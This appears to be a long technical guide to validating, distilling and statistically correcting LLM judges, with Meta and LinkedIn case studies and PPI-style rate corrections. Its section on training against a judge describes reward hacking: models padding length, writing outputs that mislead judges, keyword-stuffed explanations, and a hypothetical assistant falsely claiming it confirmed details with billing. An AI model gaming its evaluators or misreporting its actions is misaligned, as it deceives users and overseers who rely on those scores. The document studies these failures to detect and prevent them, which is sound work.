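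In simulations with 200 items, the new test accepted 98% of the judges that were truly more accurate than the people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. In trials of 18 models on 20 real datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. That rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt, though picking the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results favors the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed closely with each other (alpha of 0.90).

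Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge is good when the human labelers barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

### A live audit at Meta

Luo and Gao provide the most striking evidence for testing on live traffic. Meta's panel of judges had been in production for over a year, and reviewers found it useful as an aid. When auditors first compared the panel with carefully reviewed labels from live traffic, its net detection rate for one of the two headline defects was −0.022, meaning its verdicts carried essentially no information about whether the defect was present.

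That defect was a "model-capability gap", meaning the agent could have handled the customer's request but didn't. The other was a "knowledge-coverage gap", meaning the business had never supplied the necessary information.

| Audit | Model-capability gap | Knowledge-coverage gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
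| Human comparison at the last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The individual judges in the panel had all looked acceptable. Luo and Gao don't trace the failure to one cause, but the panel's structure helps explain it. The system reports a model-capability gap if any check finds a problem, so false flags accumulate. Ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of sound conversations would together flag about 40% of them. A team that combines several checks into one verdict therefore has to test that verdict as well as the individual checks.

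Luo and Gao also compared three ways of labelling whether an agent had completed the customer's task. Here a positive label means success, so precision is the share of "completed" labels that were right. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Agent and labeller | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Net detection rate (approx.) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
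| A: people alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| A: both together | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| B: judge alone | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| B: people alone | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| B: both together | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

The combination did best on every measure for both agents. Accuracy is again misleading, because only about a third of agent A's conversations succeeded. Marking every one a failure would have scored 67%, almost as high as the people did.

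The samples are probably small. Agent A's percentages exactly fit 78 conversations with 26 completed tasks, although a multiple of those numbers would also fit. With 26 completed tasks, the margin of error on a recall of 77% would be 16 points. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the comparison, and they say it doesn't establish that the combination is superior.

For one agent in one region, they also tracked the judge and the human reviewers over four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.55 for model-capability gaps and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three other measures, while the reviewers' rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Both then levelled off, with every rate staying within 0.05 over the next ten weeks except the judge's rate for knowledge coverage, which fell by 0.07, about two-fifths of its earlier gain.

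It's hard to say what produced the improvement, because Meta revised guidelines, released new judges, retrained reviewers and changed the audit sample during the same months, without a control group. The first audit is more useful to other teams because its finding doesn't depend on knowing the cause. It showed that a judge can seem to work well for a year while its headline number is almost meaningless.

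### Order, length and family

Some errors depend on features of an output that are unrelated to its quality. These errors matter most when a team compares things that differ in those features.

Order bias affects judges that choose between two answers. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this bias on pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Swapping the order moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with a stronger order bias also matched experts less often, even after averaging over both orders. If a judge often changes its choice when the answers are swapped, that is therefore a warning sign of poor judgement, which averaging doesn't correct.

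Length can also bias judges that score one output at a time. Zheng and colleagues' padding test from 2023 is weak evidence about today's models, so a team should measure the effect on its own judge. Suppose the new version of the support assistant writes longer replies, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of its sound conversations instead of 10%. If the true defect rate stays at 10%, the share of conversations the judge flags rises from 17% to 21.5%, and the company may withdraw a version that is no worse. To check for this, the team can compare how often the judge wrongly flags long and short conversations that people called sound. Comparing its overall flag rates wouldn't work, because long conversations may really contain more defects. With 225 sound conversations in each group, the margin on the difference is about 5.5 points, so the check would catch only a large effect.

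A judge may also favour outputs from its own model family. Arena's September 2026 finding that judges favour their own responses suggests that this is still a serious problem. If the company compares assistants built on different model families, it should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each assistant. A judge from a third family is a sensible precaution, but it still needs to be checked.

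Judges can also misapply the rubric in ways particular to a task. Baig and colleagues told both the human researchers and the models not to focus on how well each proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still focused on this. Hiding the question from the models raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs.

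### A task where newer judges did no better

Newer models have not so far fixed the problem of weak judges on TASTE. The test has 92 pairs of research proposals, and the judge has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced safety researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a model's preference for its own family's writing can't explain its choice between them. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the labels 77% of the time.

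The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including several released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Chance could also explain Fable 5's score, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 may still have some real skill, since it improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer and was the only model to improve both on pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

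The human labels needed a lot of refining to be useful for this test. When researchers first scored the proposals alone, other researchers agreed with their preferences only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals in pairs and keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and models struggled even with those. All the labels came from ten researchers, and another group might have different tastes.

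The company has to run the new judge on the human-labelled conversations, because it can't infer from a model's release date or its results on other tasks that the model will judge support conversations well. None of this implies that newer models are worse at checking these conversations, where a policy document often settles the answer.

### Whether a panel helps

If one judge is too weak, a team can use several and combine their verdicts. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the judges make different mistakes. Suppose the company used three judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 like its current one. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would raise sensitivity to 0.90 and specificity to 0.97, and the net detection rate would rise from 0.70 to 0.87. If all three made the same mistakes, the net detection rate would stay at 0.70 and the company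 would pay three times as much.

In practice, panels of LLM judges often improve little on a single judge. Calderon and colleagues found that combining models and prompts did no better than giving a single model four worked examples. When Omar and colleagues had each model vote across several prompts, 41% of model-dataset combinations passed their test, compared with 37% for a plain prompt. Voting across prompts can average out some noise, but it can't remove the model's consistent errors.

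Teams that build a panel of judges usually keep the most accurate ones and drop the rest. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that this can be a mistake when there are enough labelled examples to learn how far to trust each judge. Li tests a method that weights each judge's vote by log((right + 1)/(wrong + 1)), where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of those examples the judge got right and wrong. A judge that was right 70 times out of 100 gets a positive weight. A judge that was right 30 times gets a negative weight of the same size, so its vote counts in reverse and is just as informative. A judge that is right half the time gets zero weight. A second step then adjusts the combined probabilities to fit the labelled data.

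Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the five most accurate judges from each panel, on four benchmarks with known answers. Before the adjustment, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. After it, the full panel gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks, probably because disagreement among judges helps to identify hard cases. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes, so lower is better. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of paired answers, it averaged 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five.

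The relative difference is large, but both panels were close to perfect, since those losses correspond to giving the right answer a typical probability of 99.4% and 98.7%. Li's theoretical argument also assumes that judges' errors are independent once the right answer is known, although the advantage remained when Li removed near-duplicates from the same model families. Li used half of each benchmark for calibration, or about 175 to almost 1,500 labelled pairs.

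The support company has little reason to use a large panel, because it has about 200 conversations for tuning and weights for dozens of judges would mostly fit noise. It could reasonably try two or three judges from different families, set their weights on the tuning conversations, and test the combined verdict once on the 500 conversations it has set aside. If the second judge misses the same 10 defects as the first, the company doesn't need to pay for both.

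## Training a smaller model to imitate the judge

The support company's LLM judge is useful for tracking the defect rate, but running a large model on every conversation may cost too much or take too long. A distilled judge, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the LLM judge, can do most of the judging instead. The LLM judge provides the training labels, so the company can keep its scarce human labels for testing.

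### From teacher to student

1. Freeze the teacher, including the model version, the prompt, the rubric and the settings.
2. Sample real traffic in strata, so that every type of request, language and assistant version is well represented.
3. Have the teacher label the sample, ideally more than once.
4. Rebalance the sample so that rare labels appear often enough to learn from.
5. Fine-tune a small model on the result, using held-out teacher labels to decide when to stop.
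6. Test the finished student on human labels that played no part in tuning the teacher or training the student.

Changing the teacher halfway through labeling would make the student imitate a mixture of two standards. If the company later improves the prompt, it should relabel the whole training set instead of adding new labels to old ones.

The sample needs bad outputs as well as good ones. Chang and colleagues collected outputs from 14 models to train How2Judge, their 8-billion-parameter judge of step-by-step instructions. The models ranged from partly trained ones with a billion parameters to GPT-5. LinkedIn supplemented searches from its live traffic with "aspirational" ones that keyword search handles badly, such as "Who can help me with mortgage in the Bay Area".

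Chang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each example twice and kept only the examples where the two verdicts matched. This removes random noise but not consistent mistakes. It also removes borderline cases, which the student could learn from, so a team might prefer to keep them and train on the average of the verdicts. Either way, the second run may change little. When Biskupski and Kleber had 12 models repeat each judgment five times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%.

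Rebalancing distorts the student's probabilities. The company's teacher flags 17% of conversations. If half of the training examples are flagged, the student will overestimate the chance of a flag, as if half of all traffic were flagged. To correct this, the company multiplies the student's odds by 0.17/0.83, or about 0.2. An output of 50% then becomes 17%, and an output of 83% becomes 50%. The company can check the cut-off on its 200 tuning conversations.

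The company should run the final test on the 500 calibration conversations, after removing those customers' other conversations from the training data. Results on tuning data can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

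### A classifier or a small language model

The student can be a small generative model that writes out its verdict, as the teacher does, or a classifier that returns a probability for each label. Many classifiers are *encoders*, models like Google's BERT that process each word using the words on both sides of it and don't generate text.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared a 210-million-parameter encoder with a 600-million-parameter generative student, Qwen3, at deciding whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large open model, labelled about a million training examples. Its labels agreed with people's 97.5% of the time on a sample with 3,212 human annotations.

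The encoder matched the teacher's labels more often than the larger student did on 12 of 15 benchmarks. Its biggest lead was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions absent from the training data, where it scored 93.5% against 82.0%. It also performed about as well as a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had no special training. Both students were trained with the same amount of compute, so the larger one presumably trained on fewer examples, which favours the encoder, but a team with a fixed amount of compute faces the same trade-off.

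How much training data a student needs depends on the task. With 100,000 examples instead of a million, the encoder did about as well on multiple-choice questions and mathematics but lost some accuracy on questions about a passage of text. Accuracy on the passage questions also fell the most, from 89.2% to 84.2%, when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left the question out of the input. Judging support conversations is probably closer to this kind of task, because the judge has to understand the customer's request and can't just match an answer to a key.

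Safety classification is also closer to the company's problem because it usually has no reference answer. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used 563,216 question-and-answer pairs to compare a fine-tuned encoder with existing safety judges. On new kinds of data, the encoder beat several much larger judges, including Llama Guard 4 and a Claude-based one, but not the two strongest. The judges agreed poorly with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the training labels were noisy, which probably held the encoder back.

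Other options fall between these two types. A team can replace a generative model's text output with a classification layer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which this approach scored 5 to 43 percentage points higher on four datasets than training the same Llama 2 model to write its answer. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains classifiers on a small model's internal activations. On mathematics and science benchmarks, these classifiers came close to full LLM judges and did much better than prompting the small model for a verdict.

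A generative student can give reasons for flagging a conversation, which helps reviewers. But it can't necessarily apply a new rubric given in its prompt. Biskupski and Kleber gave custom criteria to five specialised judges and filters, including Prometheus 2, which was built to accept them. On average, all five did worse than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, though Granite 3 Guardian beat it on four of the six categories within Granite's intended use. The company's student will therefore probably be able to apply only the version of the rubric it trained on.

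### Partial and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA, the most common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, freezes those weights and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 16 adds the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which means training about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

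LoRA generally seems to perform almost as well as full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning had a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The difference was much larger at LinkedIn. *SAGE* lists three changes to the student: more examples of rare grades, full fine-tuning in place of LoRA, and a better teacher. If its successive results follow that order, the student's kappa with people on People Search rose from 0.54 to 0.56 with more examples of rare grades, to 0.67 with full fine-tuning, and to 0.73 with the better teacher.

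There are at least two possible reasons for the discrepancy. A loss averaged over all the words a student writes is a poor measure of whether it gets the verdict right, because the verdict may be one word among hundreds. LoRA is also easy to set up badly. Its best learning rate in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* was typically about 33 times that of full fine-tuning, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites work in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when applied to every linear layer. LinkedIn's settings are unknown. A sensible approach is to start with LoRA on all linear layers, tune the learning rate, and move to full fine-tuning if the student's verdicts still fall short.

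### LinkedIn's chain of judges

LinkedIn's system grades how well a job or a member's profile fits a search, from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (great). Most results that members see are graded 3 or 4, and the system suppresses those graded 0 or 1. The judge scores attributes such as job title and location separately, and fixed rules combine the scores into a grade. When a grade looks wrong, the team can trace it to an attribute.

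The teacher was OpenAI's o3. LinkedIn's four rounds of revision, which came before distillation, raised its agreement with people on People Search in these steps:

| Change | Kappa, teacher with people |
|---|---:|
| Starting point | 0.67 |
| Corrected human labels after the judge exposed errors | 0.71 |
| Clarified the policy on people's names after annotators disagreed | 0.73 |
| Clarified the scoring of industries after the judge invented evidence | 0.75 |
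| Standardised the scoring of "non-human" profiles | 0.77 |

The largest improvement came from correcting the human labels. The judge often found evidence in long profiles that annotators had missed, such as an old job at the company named in the search, and experts confirmed each correction. Other changes were to the policy, which had originally required the judge to read ambiguous searches in the most favourable way. For example, "Spencer Construction" could mean a company or a builder called Spencer. The judge applied this rule inconsistently and was often too generous, so the policy now requires the dominant meaning.

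LinkedIn then had the teacher label searches and results. It rebalanced the data so that the grades were closer to equal in number, which gave 312,000 training examples. It used these to train an open 8-billion-parameter model with the same prompt and output format as the teacher.

| Linear weighted kappa | Job Search | People Search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Between people | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Teacher with people | 0.76 | 0.77 |
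| Student with people | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The student improved most at recognising poor results. Across successive versions on People Search, its F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.85 for poor results and from 0.86 to 0.91 for good ones. LinkedIn measured these scores, like the teacher's 0.77, on the expert examples it used during revision, so they probably overstate agreement on new searches.

The cost ratios of 154 for a person, 92 for the teacher and 1 for the student probably understate the price of good human labels, because the human figure is based on the minimum price on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, for workers with no required qualifications. LinkedIn's labels came from its own product experts. At these ratios, having the teacher label 312,000 examples costs as much as about 29 million judgements by the student. LinkedIn's student makes tens of millions of judgements a day, so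 the labelling pays for itself within days.

This volume lets LinkedIn replay old searches through a new version of its search engine and grade the results before any member sees them. Choosing between candidate versions now takes three days instead of two weeks. In one test, the student revealed a 16% fall in the share of good results found for company searches. It also detected a production fault that raised the rate of poor matches by 40% in a week, while the closest measure based on members' behaviour barely moved.

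Even the student is too slow to grade results during a live search, when the system handles more than 10,000 queries a second. LinkedIn therefore distilled it again, into a 600-million-parameter model with about 40% pruned away. The smaller model learned from written reasons but outputs only one token, and a separate summariser shortens its input. Its kappa with the student is 0.767. *SAGE* doesn't report the smaller model's agreement with people, which could be noticeably lower than the student's.

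### How errors compound

Suppose a teacher matches people on 85% of items with two possible labels, and its student matches the teacher on 90%. The student differs from the teacher on 10% of items. If the teacher was right on all of these, the student matches people on only 75% of items. If the teacher was wrong on all of them, the student corrects it every time and reaches 95%. If the student's errors are unrelated to the teacher's, it matches people when both steps are right or both are wrong:

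0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%

How2Judge, which was trained on 72,920 GPT-5 labels, agreed with people more often than this calculation would predict. GPT-5 matched people on 83.0% of the 200 test items, and How2Judge matched GPT-5 on 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, How2Judge would have matched people on 76.7% of items, but it matched them on 80.5%. How2Judge differed from GPT-5 on 7 of the 34 items GPT-5 got wrong (21%), compared with 12 of the 166 GPT-5 got right (7%). A likely explanation is that the same items were hard for both models, so How2Judge differed from GPT-5 most often where GPT-5 was least reliable.

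Imitation added a net 5 errors to GPT-5's 34, so a better teacher could help How2Judge much more than closer imitation could. If a student often disagrees with a good teacher, more training data or a larger student is more useful than a better teacher.

Agreement with the teacher looks especially reassuring when defects are rare. Say the support company's student flags 90% of the conversations its teacher flags and passes 95% of those its teacher passes. The two agree on 94% of traffic. Measured against the teacher, the student's net detection rate is 0.85. If its departures from the teacher don't depend on whether a conversation is really defective, the net detection rates multiply:

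0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595

The student now falls just short of the 0.60 the company wanted for its dashboard, and it flags 19.5% of traffic when the true defect rate is 10%. The real figure could be better, as it was for How2Judge, or worse. The company can measure it by running the student on the 500 human-labelled conversations.

### New kinds of input

A student model's test results may not hold for outputs unlike those in the test. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. For each hard mathematics problem, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. They trained three base models with each of three methods, and all nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers.

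This drop may mean that the training data was out of date, or only that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Retraining on newer answers helped every judge, which is better evidence that the data was out of date. The gain reached 7.6 points with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of good and bad verdicts, but was small with ordinary fine-tuning. Retrained judges lost little accuracy on older answers. Almost all the judges did worse on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data.

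The encoder in *BERT-as-a-Judge* had much less trouble with new models. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed some models' answers from its training data, its accuracy on those models usually fell by a point or less. The encoder had a reference answer to compare with, which probably made the answering model's style less important.

When the company releases a new version of its assistant, it should test the student on conversations from that version before trusting the student's scores. Support conversations rarely come with reference answers, so the test needs labels from the teacher or from people. Having the teacher label a few hundred of the new conversations is a cheap first check for imitation errors, but only human labels can reveal mistakes that the teacher and student share.

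### Inherited preferences

A student model learns its teacher's preferences along with its standards, which can distort comparisons between systems. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how a judge model evaluates systems trained on data from a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge head-to-head comparisons between the copies.

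The leakage score measures how much higher a copy's win rate is when the judge is the model that supplied its training data than when the judge is the rival model. If GPT-4o gives the copy trained on its answers a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same copy 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this percentage across both copies.

| Judges compared | Mistral 7B copies | Qwen2.5 14B copies |
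|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for some pairs of judges and absent for others. All the high scores involve Gemini, so a team can't assume that its own judge has the same bias, or that it has none. In further tests, Li and colleagues found more leakage when the related model had written more of the training data. The smallest copies showed the most leakage.

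These experiments didn't use distilled judges, but the same risk applies to them. If the support company trains its assistant on replies written by GPT and also distils its judge from GPT, the judge may give higher scores to replies in GPT's style. The company can distil the judge from a different model family and check its error rates separately for each assistant, as it would with a judge that favours its own family.

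Chang and colleagues found no sign of family bias in rankings. How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the tested closed models in the same order, though they gave different scores.

### Training a system against its own judge

A cheap judge is also a convenient source of rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as the sum of three parts:

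judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

*Reward hacking* occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. Training reinforces whatever raises the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judging error that was rare before training can therefore become common afterwards.

Chang and colleagues saw this happen when they used How2Judge to train models to write better instructions. Longer instructions already had a small advantage. For a given topic and number of steps, text that was longer by 10% of the reference length had roughly 10–20% higher odds of passing. Training turned this into a large effect:

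| Qwen3 8B | Score from How2Judge | Length relative to reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 38.5 | about 1.0 |
| Trained without a length reward | 67.0 | 1.53 |
| Trained with a length reward | 48.6 | 1.00 |

The length reward gave full credit to answers within 20% of the reference length and less to others. Without it, the team would have reported a gain almost three times as large. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but the researchers treated the higher score as consistent with gaming.

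They then had two other judges score the models trained with the length reward.

| Gain in points | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

Most of the improvement persisted. Every gain is smaller in points under Gemini than under How2Judge, but Gemini's scores started much lower and rose by a larger proportion. GPT-5 is a weaker check because How2Judge was trained to imitate it.

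When a system has been trained on rewards from a distilled judge, a high score from an independent LLM judge is weak evidence of quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a large judge, gpt-oss-120b, labelled data to train smaller judges, which then supplied rewards for training other systems. Small judges that didn't reason before answering were easy to exploit. Systems trained with reasoning judges scored well with the large judge too, but they did so by learning to write outputs that misled it. The same outputs also misled other LLM judges on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark.

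Distilled judges may be especially vulnerable to exploitation because they are small. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within a model family, systems exploit weaker judges faster. Exploitation also doesn't require changing the system's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic prompt optimiser that raised the score by wrapping every explanation in meaningless stock phrases full of keywords that the judge rewarded.

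LinkedIn also uses its student to build the system that the student scores. It uses the student to label training data for the smaller online model, to help choose between candidate models and then to measure the winner. In two live experiments, the rate of poor matches, as measured by the student, fell by 28.9% and 50.9%. LinkedIn has better outside evidence than most, because daily active users rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. This suggests that members benefited, but it can't confirm the size of the fall in poor matches. The experiments involved job alerts, and finding more good matches also let LinkedIn send more alerts, which could have brought in users by itself.

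Reward hacking could mislead the support company even after it corrects for the judge's known errors. Suppose training teaches the assistant to say "I have confirmed this with our billing team", whether or not it has. The phrase appears in half of all defective conversations, and the judge catches only 10% of those, down from 80%. It now catches 45% of defective conversations overall. If the true defect rate stays at 10% and false flags don't change, the share of conversations the judge flags drops from 17% to 13.5%. Using the old error rates, the company would conclude that defects had halved to 5%.

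The company can anticipate some of these problems. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows that how often a system already produces outputs with a particular flaw helps predict whether training will exploit that flaw, and does so better than the judge's accuracy alone. Before training, the company can have people read a sample of outputs that the judge passed and note which mistakes recur. It can then fix the judge or add a simple rule against those mistakes. For example, a rule could check any claim about the billing team against the log of what the assistant did.

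During training, the company should use one judge for rewards and another, from a different model family, for measurement. It also needs fresh human labels on the trained assistant's conversations, because the 500 old ones predate any ways of exploiting the judge that the assistant learned in training. Labelling conversations that the judge passed is a good way to look for these exploits. Before training, 2.4% of passed conversations were defective. If the assistant used the billing phrase, 6.4% would be, so 400 labels would reveal about 25 defects instead of 10. If the company then repairs the judge and resumes training, it has to repeat the check, since the assistant may learn to exploit another weakness.

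## Correcting a measured rate with human labels

The support company now runs its LLM judge on 20,000 further conversations from the same traffic as the 500 that people labelled. The judge flags 3,600 of them, or 18%. With so many conversations, the standard error is only 0.27 percentage points, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 17.5% to 18.5%. The true defect rate is almost certainly below this range, because the judge flagged 17% of the 500 labelled conversations while people found defects in only 10%.

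The company could report the human figure of 10.0%, which has a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/500), or 1.34 percentage points. Two of the three standard ways of using the 20,000 verdicts give a less precise estimate than this, even though the verdicts carry some information about defects.

### Undoing the judge's error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest of these corrections in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate, and calling one minus specificity the false-flag rate, gives:

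true rate = (judge's rate − false-flag rate) / net detection rate

In the labelled conversations, the false-flag rate is 10% and the net detection rate is 0.70, so the corrected estimate is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.70 = 11.4%.

Every number in that formula comes from a sample and has its own error. The multiplier below for each number is how far the estimate moves when that number moves by one point.

| Number | Standard error (points) | Multiplier | Contribution (points) |
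|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge's rate, from 20,000 conversations | 0.27 | 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 | 0.39 |
| False-flag rate, from 450 sound ones | 1.41 | 0.886 / 0.70 = 1.27 | 1.79 |
| Sensitivity, from 50 defective ones | 5.66 | 0.114 / 0.70 = 0.16 | 0.92 |

The combined standard error is about 2.05 points, the square root of the sum of the squared contributions. The false-flag rate alone contributes more uncertainty than the plain human estimate has in total.

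### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's rate without using its sensitivity or specificity. On the 500 labelled conversations, the judge's rate was 7 points too high, so PPI subtracts 7 points from 18% and gets 11.0%.

To compute the standard error, we count each false flag as an error of +1, each miss as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. With 45 false flags and 10 misses, the errors average 0.07 and their variance is 55/500 − 0.07² = 0.1051. The standard error is then √(0.18 × 0.82/20,000 + 0.1051/500), or 1.48 percentage points.

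PPI++, a refinement by some of the same researchers, gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 20,000 − judge's rate on the 500)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI. The most precise weight is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, divided by the variance of the verdicts, with a small adjustment for the sizes of the two samples:

1. The covariance is 40/500 − 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.063.
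2. The variance of the verdicts is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.1411.
3. The adjustment is 20,000/20,500 = 0.976, so λ = 0.976 × 0.063/0.1411, or about 0.44.
4. The estimate is 10% + 0.44 × (18% − 17%) = 10.4%.
5. The variance is 0.09/500 + λ² × (0.1411/500 + 0.1411/20,000) − 2λ × 0.063/500, which gives a standard error of 1.12 points.

People would have to label about 720 random conversations to reach the same precision without the judge, so the judge adds the equivalent of 220 labels. People found defects in 47% of the flagged conversations and 2.4% of the passed ones, and the weight is the difference, about 45 points. Each extra flag therefore corresponds to a little under half an extra defect.

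| Estimate | Weight on the judge | Defect rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 10.0% | 1.34 |
| PPI++ | 0.44 | 10.4% | 1.12 |
| PPI | 1 | 11.0% | 1.48 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 11.4% | 2.05 |

### Why two corrections do worse than no judge

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction equals the PPI++ formula with a weight of one divided by the net detection rate, so it fits in the same table. The judge flagged 17% of the 500 and 18% of the 20,000. The four estimates of the true defect rate differ only in how much they adjust for that one-point difference.

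The rise may well be noise, since the judge's rate on 500 conversations has a standard error of 1.7 points. Some of this noise comes from how many defects the 500 happened to contain. If they contained too few, the human rate and the judge's rate would both be low, and raising the estimate a little corrects for this. But much of the noise comes from false flags, which are unrelated to defects, and a large weight adds that noise to the estimate. For this judge, any weight above about 0.87 gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

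PPI fails here because the judge's errors vary more than the human labels do. The judge is wrong on 55 of the 500 conversations, and only 50 are defective. This is likely to be common when defects are rare. If the true rate is 3%, even a judge with 95% accuracy makes more errors than there are defects. Rogan–Gladen has a further disadvantage because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't directly use the 10% defect rate found in the random sample.

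Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the ordering holds generally. In large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as either. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ also matches the maximum likelihood estimate, and no other well-behaved estimator can be more precise using the same information. Having the judge read more conversations wouldn't help much, since even an unlimited number would raise the estimate's precision from the equivalent of 720 human labels to about 727.

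### How the intervals perform

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges and supplies a confidence interval. The interval's formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the judge's count. These additions make the interval more reliable in small samples. For the support company, the interval is 7.4% to 15.7%. The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled outputs as on the rest.

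Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations where both assumptions held. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 200 human labels and 1,000 judged outputs, with 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. The 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate. Intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never contained it, except at the few rates where false positives and misses roughly cancel.

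They then tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random tenth of the votes as human labels and repeated the split 100 times. Coverage ranged from 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

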